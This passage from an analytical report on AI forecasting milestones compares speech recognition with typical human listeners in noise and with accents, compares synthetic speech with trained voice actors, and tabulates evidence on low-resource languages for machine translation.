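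Radford and colleagues also compared Whisper with professional transcribers. They sent 25 recordings of broadcasts, telephone and internet calls, and meetings to five transcription services. Four used only people, and their combined error rate was a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. The fifth gave its transcribers computer assistance, and its error rate was 1.15 percentage points lower than Whisper's.

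The comparison used only 25 recordings, so these small gaps aren't very precise. OpenAI had also developed its text-standardising rules by looking at Whisper's own transcripts, which may have favoured Whisper slightly. But a machine this close to paid transcribers on such a mixture of recordings is very likely better than most people at transcription. The comparison didn't deliberately test noise and accents.

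### People and machines in the same noise

Researchers describe how noisy a recording is by its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise on a scale of decibels (dB):

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

At 0 dB the speech and the noise are equally powerful. At 10 dB the speech is ten times as powerful, and at −10 dB it is a tenth as powerful.

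Typical people are quite bad at this task. Harrington mixed her clips with a steady noise that has the same balance of pitches as speech. Her participants got 84.4% of the words right at 6 dB, 69.2% at 0 dB, where the noise is as powerful as the speech, and 49.4% at −3 dB. The speakers all had a standard southern English accent, which people across the UK hear constantly, so stronger accents would presumably have lowered the scores. She didn't test a machine, but her figures suggest that a recogniser could get about three words in ten wrong at 0 dB and still match a typical listener.

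Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, compared native speakers of British English with two recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. Listeners and recognisers transcribed sentences in steady noise and in pub noise, at several levels. In some recordings the speaker wore a face mask. People beat wav2vec 2.0 and the smaller version of Whisper. The large version beat people in every condition except pub noise, where the two were about equal.

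The University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* reports that the sentences came without context and were hard to predict. Whisper therefore couldn't rely much on guessing the next word, which makes its result more impressive. It only tied with human listeners in pub noise, the condition most like a real "noisy environment". A tie meets the milestone, although the test could have missed a small difference.

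More recent systems have done better. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) had 20 people transcribe English recordings of about 11 seconds each, at levels from −2.5 to 10 dB. The listeners could pause and replay each recording freely. The table shows word accuracy, which is 100% minus the WER.

| Transcriber | Clean speech | Noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% |
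| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% |
| Whisper Base (English only) | 97.0% | 85.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 96.1% | 70.2% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% |

In noise, the 20 listeners made nearly three times as many errors as Parakeet, a speech recogniser from the chipmaker Nvidia. They came from diverse backgrounds, and if many weren't native English speakers, the noise would have reduced their accuracy more than a typical native listener's. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because all of them got more than 90% of the words right without noise.

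The lower rows suggest that machines caught up with ordinary listeners around 2022, before anybody had run the experiments to show it. The 2020 recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, beat people on clean speech but was 15 points behind them in noise, so the early results on audiobooks were a poor guide to this milestone. Whisper Base, one of the smaller models in OpenAI's 2022 family, matched people in noise, though the tie is only approximate because the comparison used 20 listeners.

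Other results are less favourable to speech recognition. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* compared Whisper with 20 Saudi students at transcribing Arabic sentences over the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. As the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 10 dB to −10 dB, the students' error rate rose from 5% to 40% and Whisper's from 6% to 45%. Whisper was slightly worse at all four levels tested, though the difference wasn't significant. The students were a strong comparison group, since they were about 21 and could replay each sentence as often as they liked.

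However, the figures in that paper are inconsistent. At −10 dB, its breakdown by type of sentence gives error rates of 32% and 18% for the students and 25% and 20% for Whisper. Half of the sentences were of each type, so the breakdown implies overall rates of about 25% for the students and 22.5% for Whisper, which would put Whisper ahead, rather than the reported 40% and 45%. The study is therefore weak evidence either way. The survey's description of the milestone doesn't name any languages, so a machine can meet it in English alone.

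*Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports the worst result for machines. People understood 80% of the key words when the noise was as loud as the speech, while a recogniser had an error rate above 80% in heavy noise. But the study tested only nine listeners and one recogniser, and took some of its human figures from earlier studies. Such a high error rate is hard to reconcile with the other experiments, so it may reflect that recogniser or unusually severe noise.

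### Accents

Speech recognisers make many more errors with some speakers than with others. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) found that systems from five large American companies had an average word error rate (WER) of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Radford and colleagues measured a WER of 16.2% for Whisper on interviews with speakers of African American English. That was less than half the rate for wav2vec 2.0, but four times Whisper's own rate on recorded talks.

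These gaps matter a great deal to the people the systems mistranscribe. But like Whisper's higher error rates on Scottish speech, they count against the milestone only if typical listeners do better on the same recordings.

Two studies have compared machines with listeners in this way. *Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* (2024) is closer to the survey's wording because it combines foreign accents with noise. It compared four recognisers with human listeners on English spoken as a second language, and Whisper was at least as accurate as the listeners. According to *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, Whisper managed this only when the noise was fairly quiet.

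Huisman, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech*, compared speech recognisers with native Dutch listeners on the speech of children, older adults and Flemish speakers. The recognisers did about as well as the listeners and sometimes better. These initial results cover voices and accents rather than noise, but they are evidence against the idea that people have a large advantage when a speaker sounds unusual.

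No study has yet compared speech recognition with ordinary listeners across a wide range of accents in realistic noise, so the evidence on accents is more limited than the evidence on noise.

### Echoes, distant microphones and overlapping voices

Microphone placement makes a big difference to accuracy. On recordings of business meetings, Whisper's WER in 2022 was 16.9% when each speaker wore a headset and 36.4% when a single microphone recorded everyone from a distance. The CHiME challenges, a series of competitions in recognising speech in everyday noise, include recordings of dinner parties where people talk over each other in a kitchen or living room. Whisper had a WER of 25.5% on these, compared with 65.8% for wav2vec 2.0.

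Radford and colleagues didn't report how people do on the same recordings, so we can't say whether 25.5% is worse than a typical listener would do. A guest at the dinner party would follow the conversation easily, helped by having two ears and seeing who is talking. *Moravec's Paradox* reports that listeners correctly repeated one of several voices coming from different directions 92% of the time, while the recogniser often mixed up the speakers or produced gibberish. Someone transcribing a recording from one microphone can't see the speakers or hear which direction each voice comes from.

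The survey's wording covers only some of these difficulties. It clearly includes speech in a café with other customers talking in the background. It doesn't require the machine to transcribe several people at once or work out who said what, though products now attempt this. For example, Meta's Muse Voice Transcribe transcribes live speech and labels each speaker (Stasimioti, 2026, *Meta Launches Muse Voice Transcribe for Multilingual Transcription*).

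*Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) found that people did significantly better than Google's recogniser and Whisper on most recordings degraded by simulated radio faults. This matters for emergency services, but it seems to fall outside the forecast's wording, because a bad radio link damages the signal itself rather than making the environment noisy.

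Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, gave Whisper the kind of test that clinics use to diagnose hearing loss. The test finds the signal-to-noise ratio at which a listener gets half of the words right, so a lower ratio means better hearing. The largest version of Whisper scored as "mildly hearing impaired" on unpredictable American English sentences, played without the echoes found in every real room. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* summarises a similar study, in which modern recognisers ranged from normal to mildly impaired.

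In rooms with echoes, Whisper needed an SNR at least 5.9 dB higher than people did, so the speech had to be almost four times as powerful relative to the noise. But Hoffner and colleagues ran that part of the study in German, and found that switching to German by itself raises the SNR Whisper needs by 4.9 dB. Subtracting this, the gap in English could be as small as 1 dB, though this is a rough calculation because the language penalty may vary between rooms. They used the same penalty to estimate that Whisper can beat people with normal hearing in American English when there are no echoes.

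People probably still had some advantage over Whisper in echoing rooms in 2025. It's less clear that they would have one over the best systems of 2026, or that it would be noticeable. For *A Semi-spontaneous Dutch Speech Dataset for Speech Enhancement and Speech Recognition*, de Groot, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 80 people talking in noisy public buildings. Five of the eight recognisers they tried had error rates below 22%. Harrington's results suggest that an ordinary person would have a similar error rate at an SNR between 0 and 6 dB, although her speakers, language and noise were all different.

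### Invented and missing text

People and machines make different errors when words are unclear. Harrington's participants mostly left a gap, and missing words made up 57% of their errors at 6 dB and 73% at −3 dB. Added words never made up more than 9%. Whisper tends to write a complete, grammatical sentence whether or not it matches the sound. In de Oliveira and colleagues' tests, Whisper models left out the fewest words but added the most when the noise was loud.

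Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating the same words. In the worst case, it added more than 20 words for each word spoken, for a WER above 2,000%. De Oliveira and colleagues counted such transcripts as 0% accurate rather than negative, which inflates Whisper's average accuracy. Parakeet is a better guide here because its design makes it process the sound in order, while Whisper's decoder can attend to any part of the recording at any time and so can lose its place.

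An invented sentence in a transcript can do much more harm than a gap, because the reader has no way of spotting it. Word error rate (WER) doesn't measure this difference, which could be serious in a police interview or a doctor's notes. *Evaluation of recognition errors of hybrid and transformer-based ASR systems* (2025) examined how often errors change the meaning, using passages from German lectures where recognisers had gone wrong. Whisper had kept the meaning in 90% of them.

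People also invent text when they transcribe. One of Harrington's participants heard the clip about never getting to know the staff and wrote "It's hard when you spend all day working". Invented text would count against the milestone if machines produced it so often that an ordinary person's transcript was usually more useful, but there's no sign of that for speech a listener can mostly make out.

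Some current products transcribe normal speech accurately but miss many whispered words. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a comparison of live dictation systems published in November, measured error rates of 0.8% to 2.5% on normal speech. When the speaker whispered, several of the systems dropped between 26% and 32% of the words, while the rest dropped at most 3%. At least some of the loss occurred because the components that detect speech didn't pass the sound on to the recogniser. The survey's feasibility test requires only one good system, so these failures don't affect the result.

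### Dating the milestone

Most of the well-known tests compared machines with professionals, which for years made machines look further from matching a typical human than they were. IBM's transcribers were better than a typical human, but nobody measured by how much. The participants in Harrington's study and the Hamburg listeners in de Oliveira and colleagues' study are much closer to the person the survey describes, and they made far more mistakes than the professionals.

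On a narrow test, speech recognition matched a typical listener in 2016, when Microsoft's system did as well as professional transcribers on telephone calls. The date would be 2015 if audiobooks counted, but transcribing someone reading aloud in a quiet room is a very different task. Even 2016 is generous, because the systems had trained on many of the speakers in the Switchboard test and did much worse than IBM's transcribers on the CallHome test.

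The 2016 date is also nearly useless for judging the forecasts. Microsoft made its announcement about four months after the survey, so under the feasibility clause a lab could already have done the narrow task when the researchers answered. They expected transcription to take another eight or ten years, so most of them must have been thinking of a harder task, presumably one that included the accents and noise.

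Speech recognition met the full wording of the forecast in 2024. In February, Whisper matched listeners on foreign-accented English in noise, and in November Patman and Chodroff showed that it equalled native listeners in pub noise and beat them in the other conditions. Later evidence mostly agrees, and the margin in de Oliveira and colleagues' experiment is large.

Speech recognition systems matched typical listeners before experiments showed it. The version of Whisper that Patman and Chodroff tested came out in late 2023, and the result for Whisper Base suggests that the 2022 models were already about as good as ordinary listeners. The plausible range is therefore 2022 to 2024, and the evidence is reasonably strong by 2024. Matching listeners could have been feasible as early as 2021, if a top lab could have done it a full year before Whisper's release.

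People who have graded this forecast disagree about the milestone, and a strict reader could still argue that it hasn't been met. That reader would want a single experiment with many accents in a real room with echoes, and could point out that Whisper did worse than people when Hoffner and colleagues added echoes. But the survey's wording required only "a variety of accents" and "a noisy environment", and a typical human also misses many words in a loud pub.

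## Can an expert listener still tell a synthetic reading from a voice actor?

The translation and transcription milestones compare machines with people who have no special skill. The standard for reading aloud is stricter, because the machine has to sound like a trained performer to an expert listener. By late 2024, ordinary listeners who heard single sentences could barely tell the best synthetic voices from real ones. But in a 2026 experiment with trained actors as the real voices, ordinary listeners picked out the human about four times in five.

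### From text to sound

To read a sentence aloud, a machine usually starts by converting the text into phonemes, the individual sounds of a language. English spelling is a poor guide to these (the two a's in "magazine" sound different), so many systems use a separate program for this step.

Next, the system predicts how long each phoneme should last. *NaturalSpeech* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a Microsoft system in which a network predicts these lengths and stretches the list of phonemes to fit. The system divides time into slices of about 12 milliseconds, so a vowel that lasts a tenth of a second fills eight or nine of them. Many systems also predict how pitch and loudness rise and fall.

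Timing and pitch are difficult because a sentence has no single correct reading. In "She loaded the magazine", a good reader stresses "She" if somebody has just asked who loaded it, and "magazine" if the question was whether she had loaded the rifle. The training recordings contain many readings of similar sentences, and a network trained to predict their average produces flat speech.

The machine then produces a spectrogram, the same kind of grid that Whisper makes from a recording. A component called a vocoder turns the grid into a waveform, the list of air-pressure measurements that a loudspeaker plays. The spectrogram leaves out some of the fine detail of the sound, so the vocoder has to generate it. Some newer systems replace the spectrogram with a code that a network has learned.

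### From WaveNet to copied voices

Older systems either joined snippets of recorded speech, which left audible seams, or generated smooth speech that sounded muffled. WaveNet, which DeepMind published a few months after the 2016 survey, generated the waveform directly, one measurement at a time. This made speech sound much more natural, but WaveNet had to generate 16,000 measurements in sequence for each second of audio.

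The following year, *Tacotron* (Wang, Skerry-Ryan and colleagues, 2017) replaced most of the separately engineered stages with one network that turned letters into sound a slice at a time. Listeners rated its speech 3.82 out of 5 on average. Its successor, Tacotron 2, used a similar network to produce a spectrogram and a modified WaveNet to convert the spectrogram into audio. *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (2017) describes the speech as difficult to distinguish from a real person's.

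Systems of this kind typically learned a voice from many hours of one person's recordings. NaturalSpeech, for example, was trained on about 24 hours from a single narrator. In *VALL-E 2* (2024), Chen, Liu and colleagues, another Microsoft team, described a system that could copy a voice from about three seconds of audio.

VALL-E 2 uses a codec, a program that compresses sound. It divides a recording into about 75 steps a second and describes each step with eight tokens, entries from a fixed list. The first token gives a rough version of the sound and the other seven add detail. One Transformer predicts the first token of each step, much as a language model predicts the next piece of text. A second Transformer predicts the other seven, and a decoder turns the tokens back into a waveform.

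VALL-E 2 copies a voice from a short sample. It takes the sample's audio tokens, a transcript of the sample and the new text, and continues the sequence of audio tokens. It was trained on 50,000 hours of audiobooks by about 7,000 readers. People rarely change voice halfway through a recording, so the most plausible continuation is in the same voice.

VALL-E 2 also needs some randomness. An earlier version could produce endless silence when it always chose the most likely token, because silence is most likely to be followed by more silence. VALL-E 2 normally picks at random from the most likely tokens, and it picks from a wider set when one token has come up too often.

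### What rating scales can't show

A mean opinion score (MOS) comes from listeners who rate one recording at a time, and Tan and colleagues showed that it can miss differences listeners hear when they compare recordings directly. They tested VITS, an earlier system, on 50 sentences with 20 judges. It averaged 4.49, effectively tied with the human recordings at 4.52. When judges heard the two versions of each sentence side by side and scored the difference from −3 to 3, VITS came out 0.19 points behind, a gap far too consistent to be due to chance.

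The average score from such a side-by-side test is a comparative mean opinion score, or CMOS. It is more sensitive than MOS, but a CMOS of zero doesn't show that listeners can't tell the two recordings apart. Suppose ten listeners can all hear which voice is synthetic. If five like its clear diction and score it +2, while the other five miss the warmth of the human voice and score it −2, the CMOS is zero.

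Scores from different experiments aren't comparable. The judges in Tan and colleagues' main test gave the human narrator an average of 4.58. When other researchers played recordings of the same narrator to a different group a year later, she averaged 3.81.

### Three claims of parity

Three teams have reported that their systems matched or beat human recordings in side-by-side tests. Positive scores favour the machine.

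| System | Human readers | Test | Average score | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalSpeech (2022) | One audiobook narrator | 50 sentences, 20 judges | −0.01 | −3 to 3 |
| StyleTTS 2 (2023) | The same narrator | 80 short texts, US crowd workers | +0.28 | −6 to 6 |
| StyleTTS 2 (2023) | Many speakers with various accents | 80 short texts, US crowd workers | −0.02 | −6 to 6 |
| VALL-E 2 (2024) | 40 audiobook readers | 40 clips of 4 to 10 seconds, 20 judges | +0.03 | −3 to 3 |
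| VALL-E 2 (2024) | 60 speakers with various accents | 60 sentences, 20 judges | +0.21 | −3 to 3 |

NaturalSpeech has the most careful procedure of the three. Tan and colleagues let the judges throw out human recordings with strange rhythms, which made the test harder for the machine. Without this step the machine would have scored +0.09.

*StyleTTS 2* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2023) cast doubt on NaturalSpeech's tie with the narrator. Listeners rated the paper's own system 0.28 points above the narrator and 1.07 above NaturalSpeech. If one score can be subtracted from the other, these listeners would have put NaturalSpeech about 0.8 points below the narrator.

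We should be suspicious of a test in which a machine sounds more human than a person does. Li and colleagues suspect that the narrator scored lower because the clips came from the middle of audiobooks. She read each sentence to follow the one before, so her delivery could seem odd out of context. The machine's advantage disappeared on a database of speakers reading separate sentences. It also did worse with voices it hadn't trained on, averaging 4.15 compared with 4.60 for the human recordings.

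VALL-E 2's result is weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues count it as parity because the machine's average scores were higher than the recordings', but a lead of 0.03 points on 40 clips could easily be chance. The test using speakers with various accents also can't have been very demanding, because the original VALL-E outscored those speakers too, although it had lost clearly to the audiobook readers.

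None of these human readers was a good substitute for a voice actor. The audiobooks came from LibriVox, whose volunteers record books, and the other speakers read sentences for a research database. The clips were also very short, averaging less than seven seconds in the narrator's collection.

### Asking listeners directly

In other experiments, listeners judge whether a voice belongs to a person or a machine, which is much closer to the survey's wording. The share of fakes they catch doesn't show on its own whether they can hear a difference. A listener who hears none could still catch every fake by calling every recording fake, or miss every fake by calling every recording human. To tell whether synthetic voices are indistinguishable from real ones, we need to know whether listeners call both human equally often.

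Psychologists call a correct answer of "human" a hit and a wrong one a false alarm. They combine the two rates into a measure of how well somebody can tell the recordings apart:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A $d'$ of zero means that the listener can't tell the difference. We can also use it to estimate how often the listener would be right if they heard one human and one synthetic recording and had to pick the human:

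$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the reverse of $z$.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service from ElevenLabs to copy the voices of 220 Americans. Each of 300 listeners heard about 40 clips averaging five seconds, half of them synthetic.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used the same company's software to make clones of 40 real speakers and generic voices that didn't imitate anyone in particular. In October 2024, three groups of 50 British listeners judged single-sentence clips. One group heard generic and real voices, another heard clones and real voices, and the third heard all three kinds.

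*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports on an online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from 138 systems of varying quality. Players saw the right answer after every round. Commercial systems fooled them most often.

The last column of the table applies the formulas to each experiment's average rates, so it is only approximate.

| Synthetic voices | Listeners | Real voices called human | Synthetic voices called human | Estimated score when picking the human from a pair |
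|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, beside real voices only | 50 | 81% | 41% | 78% |
| Clones, beside real voices only | 50 | 62% | 58% | 53% |
| Generic, all three kinds together | 50 | 72% | 39% | 73% |
| Clones, all three kinds together | 50 | 72% | 70% | 52% |
| Clones of 220 Americans | 300 | 67% | 39% | 70% |
| Commercial systems in the online game | 1,768 | 64% | 39% | 68% |

In most rows, synthetic voices often fool people but still sound less human than real ones. If 39% of clones pass as human, a scammer has a good chance of fooling someone, but the milestone requires clones to pass as often as real voices, which do so 67% of the time.

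The clones in Lavan and colleagues' experiments come very close to this, though they may not have been perfect. The failure of the generic voices doesn't matter, because the survey allows the machine to use any voice. When all three kinds of voice appeared together, listeners told clones from real voices slightly but significantly better than chance. When only clones and real voices appeared, listeners weren't significantly better than chance, but the 90% interval for the estimated score on a pair runs from about 50% to 55.5%, which narrowly fails an equivalence test with a limit of 55%.

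Lavan and colleagues also removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both human and synthetic speech, and regenerated any synthetic clip that had an obvious fault. The survey's machine takes a passage and outputs a recording, so no person can discard bad takes, though the machine could select from several takes automatically. VALL-E 2, for example, can generate five versions of a sentence and use other software to select one.

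Barrington and colleagues tested clones from the same company, and their listeners were much better at detecting them. One reason may be that their clips included unscripted answers, which give listeners more clues. Among the 300 listeners, six recordings were classified correctly by everyone who heard them, and all six were real. Five of these were unscripted, with audible mouth clicks, background noise and "ums". In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 77% on unscripted clips and 57% on scripted ones. The scripted figure, which isn't far above chance, is more relevant here because the milestone is about reading a text aloud.

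The online game shows why the detection rate is misleading by itself. Players identified 73% of fakes in an earlier version in 2021 and 71% in 2026, but accuracy on real recordings fell from 73% to 64%, so people had become worse at telling the two apart.

Müller and Choong conclude that people still hear the flaws in synthetic speech but have become suspicious of real recordings. Suspicion alone can't explain the results, because suspicious listeners should also catch more fakes, and these players didn't. The fakes probably also became more convincing. The comparison is rough, since the two games used different systems.

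Synthetic speech passed as human more often in some smaller experiments. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) played listeners eight human and eight synthetic clips of phone scams. Most listeners labelled six of the synthetic clips human, and most labelled five of the human clips AI. Many assumed that only people hesitate, but they couldn't tell real hesitations from ones the researchers had added to the synthetic speech. Sixteen clips are too few to show that synthetic speech generally sounds more human than real speech. The errors also reflect listeners' expectations more than their hearing, and an expert may know that hesitations don't prove a speaker is human.

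### Against trained actors

The best recent evidence comes from an experiment in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026). It used 120 short replies that trained actors had improvised as customer-service staff. Six commercial systems, including ones from Google, OpenAI and ElevenLabs, spoke the same words in eight voices each. Listeners heard the customer's previous line, then the actor and a machine in random order, and chose the one that sounded more like a real person.

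Listeners chose the machine 19% of the time, when indistinguishable voices would have scored 50%. All six systems did significantly worse than the actors, even though the researchers had passed every recording through a simulated telephone line, which hides many differences in sound quality. The 99 listeners who answered this question were members of the public, and experts should find the task easier.

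Another group of listeners heard the same pairs and chose which agent they would rather talk to. They picked the machine 36% of the time, and the most popular system, from the company Cartesia, tied with the actors at 49%. This result illustrates a problem with preference scores, since people can like a machine as much as an actor and still hear that it isn't a person.

Automatic measures of naturalness were an even worse guide. Three widely used programs rated the actors below all six systems.

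The 19% is not conclusive for reading aloud, partly because the actors were improvising, which seems harder to imitate than reading. The actors also knew what was going on in the conversation, while the systems were given only a transcript of a single reply, with no directions. Some of the systems were small models built for speed, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts, which came last.

The average also covers 48 voices, and Girard and colleagues found that the voices within one system differed nearly as much as the systems did. One good voice would be enough to meet the milestone, but it would have to be far above the average to reach 50%, and then it would have to reach 50% with experts too.

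*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment with fake political speeches in which listeners found synthetic imitations of politicians harder to spot than imitations by a voice actor. Imitation is a different task from ordinary reading because the actor has to hide their own voice.

### How much better would an expert do?

The experiments described so far used the public, so we have to estimate how much an expert's training would help.

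Practice helps a little. In the online game, people averaged 67% in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 averaged 71%. Players stopped improving after about 20 rounds. Those who gave themselves the top rating for computer skills did about four percentage points better than the rest, but that rating doesn't measure expertise with voices.

Listeners may also hear a difference between real and synthetic speech without recognising what it means. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), people did worse than chance at detecting synthetic speech, yet they ranked real speech highest for recording quality, partly synthetic speech next and fully synthetic speech last. An expert who had learned to associate that drop in quality with synthetic speech could do much better on the same recordings.

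Linguists can describe some of these differences. *Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features* (2024) presents a course that teaches students to listen for cues that experts had identified in spoken English. The same cues had improved software for detecting fakes in earlier work. Only telling people about deepfakes hadn't significantly improved their accuracy at spotting them.

We can't infer from tests on amateurs how well an experienced audio engineer would do against the best system of 2026. If the public can barely beat chance with a good clone, an engineer might be right 60% of the time or 90%, and whether the milestone has been met depends on that number.

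### Passages, fiction and dialogue

The survey also specified "a written passage", which gives the machine more chances to make a mistake than a short clip would. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners judged longer clips more accurately, although in their follow-up they couldn't fully separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech.

Developers who claimed parity for their systems recognised that passages are harder. Tan and colleagues listed expressive voices and long audiobooks among their remaining challenges. Li and colleagues called for better tests of speech that depends on a longer context.

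Fiction is probably the hardest kind of passage. The narrator has to give each character a recognisable way of speaking, keep it up for hours and decide whether a line such as "She loaded the magazine" should sound threatening or routine. *Audiobook-CC* (2025) describes a system for doing this with several voices. Listeners gave it average scores of 4.06 for narration, 3.93 for dialogue and 4.13 for whole chapters. It clearly beat two other systems, but these scores can't show how it compares with a human narrator. The two groups of listeners mentioned earlier gave the same person 3.81 and 4.58, and 4.13 falls between them.

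A more recent test, in *TontaubeV1* (2026), focused on the faults that show up in passages. Listeners heard two systems read the same English passages and chose the one whose pauses, emphasis and rhythm better suited the text. They preferred TontaubeV1 to an openly available rival in 281 of 400 comparisons, or 70%. Ordinary people can still hear differences between systems, but two human narrators might divide listeners just as unevenly, so the result doesn't prove that either system sounds artificial.

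Evidence from audiobooks is mostly about which narration listeners prefer. *Audio-Based Understanding of Audiobook Narration Appeal* (2026) cites research in which listeners preferred human narration to synthetic narration. This is weak evidence that listeners can tell the two apart, since they would have less reason to prefer the human if they couldn't. But they could also prefer the human because they find a particular synthetic narrator dull, and human narrators can be dull too.

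Whether fiction matters depends on how we read "a written passage". Taken literally, a machine that reads only encyclopedia entries convincingly could meet the description. But the survey describes a general ability, and a voice actor can read whatever page you hand them. The more natural reading is that the machine should handle most ordinary passages, including ones with some dialogue, but needn't match the best narrator of a difficult novel.

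### Does detection software count?

Software is better than people at recognising synthetic speech. In the online game, Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 69% for the players. It did worse on systems that predict audio tokens, as VALL-E 2 does, catching about 84% of their clips. Detectors tend to do badly on systems they weren't trained on.

These results shouldn't affect the verdict, because the survey specifies a listener. Software can detect tiny regularities in a waveform that no one could hear, and developers can add them on purpose. Barrington and colleagues recommend watermarks, hidden signals that identify a recording as synthetic without changing how it sounds. If detection by software counted, a lab with a perfect synthetic voice would fail the milestone as soon as it added a watermark.

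The same reasoning applies to an expert who looks at a spectrogram. Good headphones and repeated listening seem fair, since both are part of careful listening. A detector's success shows that synthetic and real speech still differ, but not that the difference is audible, though an expert might learn to hear some of it.

### Dating the milestone

Synthetic speech met the narrow test for reading aloud in 2024. In October of that year, listeners in a study by Lavan and colleagues could hardly distinguish cloned voices from real ones when both read a single sentence. NaturalSpeech had tied with a human narrator in ratings in 2022, but the survey's test requires more than equal ratings, and the later comparison with StyleTTS 2 makes that tie look doubtful.

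The clones came from a product that was already on sale, so under the feasibility clause the narrow task was probably possible by late 2023. But this is a very limited version of the milestone, because the listeners weren't experts, the human readers weren't voice actors, and nobody read a whole passage.

As of early December 2026, the evidence doesn't show that any machine can meet the milestone's full wording, so the milestone has no date yet. The experiment with trained actors suggests that the commercial systems it tested can't meet it, since they didn't fool even the public.

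The best argument that the milestone has still been met rests on the feasibility clause. Commercial systems have to work in many voices and respond quickly at a low price, but one of the richest labs could spend a year on a single English voice, with hundreds of hours of studio recordings from one actor and as much computing time per sentence as it liked. Given how close ordinary voice clones came in 2024, such a system might well fool an expert on a page of plain non-fiction, though it would be much less likely to on a scene with three characters arguing.

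The milestone is more likely unmet than met, but the evidence is weaker than it is for translation or transcription. We lack a test in which people who work with voices compare a voice actor with the best available system on whole passages, including some with dialogue.

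## Do languages with little data change the verdict?

The translation milestone requires a machine to translate "most popular languages", while the transcription and speech synthesis milestones have no condition about languages. Low-resource languages, which have little digital text or recorded speech for training, can therefore change only the translation verdict, and only if enough of them count as popular.

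### Which languages are popular?

"Most popular languages" can mean more than half of the popular languages or the few that are most popular. The phrase just before it, "for most types of text", suggests the first reading. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* doesn't define "popular", so we also have to choose how to rank languages.

The table lists the 30 languages with the most speakers in 2026, including second-language speakers. The evidence for a language is direct if the 2025 WMT competition compared machine translations into it with an agency's. It is indirect if WMT made no such comparison but at least 0.1% of the most visited websites use the language, and weak otherwise.

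| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of websites | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,493 | 49.3% | Indirect |
| Mandarin Chinese | 1,183 | 1.1% | Direct |
| Hindi | 611 | Under 0.1% | Weak |
| Spanish | 561 | 6.0% | Indirect |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 335 | 0.5% | Indirect |
| French | 334 | 4.5% | Indirect |
| Bengali | 274 | Under 0.1% | Weak |
| Portuguese | 269 | 4.1% | Indirect |
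| Indonesian | 255 | 1.0% | Indirect |
| Urdu | 246 | Under 0.1% | Weak |
| Russian | 210 | 3.7% | Direct |
| German | 133 | 5.9% | Direct |
| Japanese | 126 | 5.1% | Direct |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 121 | Under 0.1% | Weak |
| Egyptian Arabic | 118 | Counted as Arabic | Direct |
| Marathi | 99 | Under 0.1% | Weak |
| Vietnamese | 97 | 1.0% | Indirect |
| Telugu | 96 | Under 0.1% | Weak |
| Swahili | 95 | Under 0.1% | Weak |
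| Hausa | 94 | Under 0.1% | Weak |
| Turkish | 94 | 1.6% | Indirect |
| Western Punjabi | 90 | Under 0.1% | Weak |
| Tagalog | 87 | Under 0.1% | Weak |
| Tamil | 86 | Under 0.1% | Weak |
| Cantonese (Yue) | 86 | Counted as Chinese | Weak |
| Shanghainese (Wu) | 83 | Counted as Chinese | Weak |
| Iranian Persian | 82 | 1.1% | Indirect |
| Korean | 82 | 0.8% | Direct |
| Amharic | 78 | Under 0.1% | Weak |
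| Thai | 71 | 0.3% | Indirect |

Machines beat the agency or came close to it in all six languages with direct evidence. Another ten have plenty of text, so there's no obvious reason for machines to do much worse in them. The evidence is weak for the remaining 14, which account for about 28% of the speakers in the table, counting each person once for every language they speak.

The website figures may understate how much text some of these languages have. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that 3.77% of all web pages are in Hindi, more than in French, 1.48% are in Bengali and 0.83% are in Urdu. The shares are much lower on the million most visited sites, but still at least 0.2% for all three. If we accept these estimates, the three languages move from weak to indirect evidence.

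The verdict also depends on how far down the list "popular" goes:

| Languages that count as popular | Direct or indirect evidence | The same, using OBDILCI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 most spoken | 7 | 10 |
| 20 most spoken | 12 | 15 |
| 30 most spoken | 16 | 19 |
| All 38 with at least 50 million speakers | 18 | 21 |
| 30 most used on websites | 30 | 30 |

In every row except the fourth, more than half of the languages have at least indirect evidence for machines. The fourth row also exceeds half if OBDILCI's figures are used.

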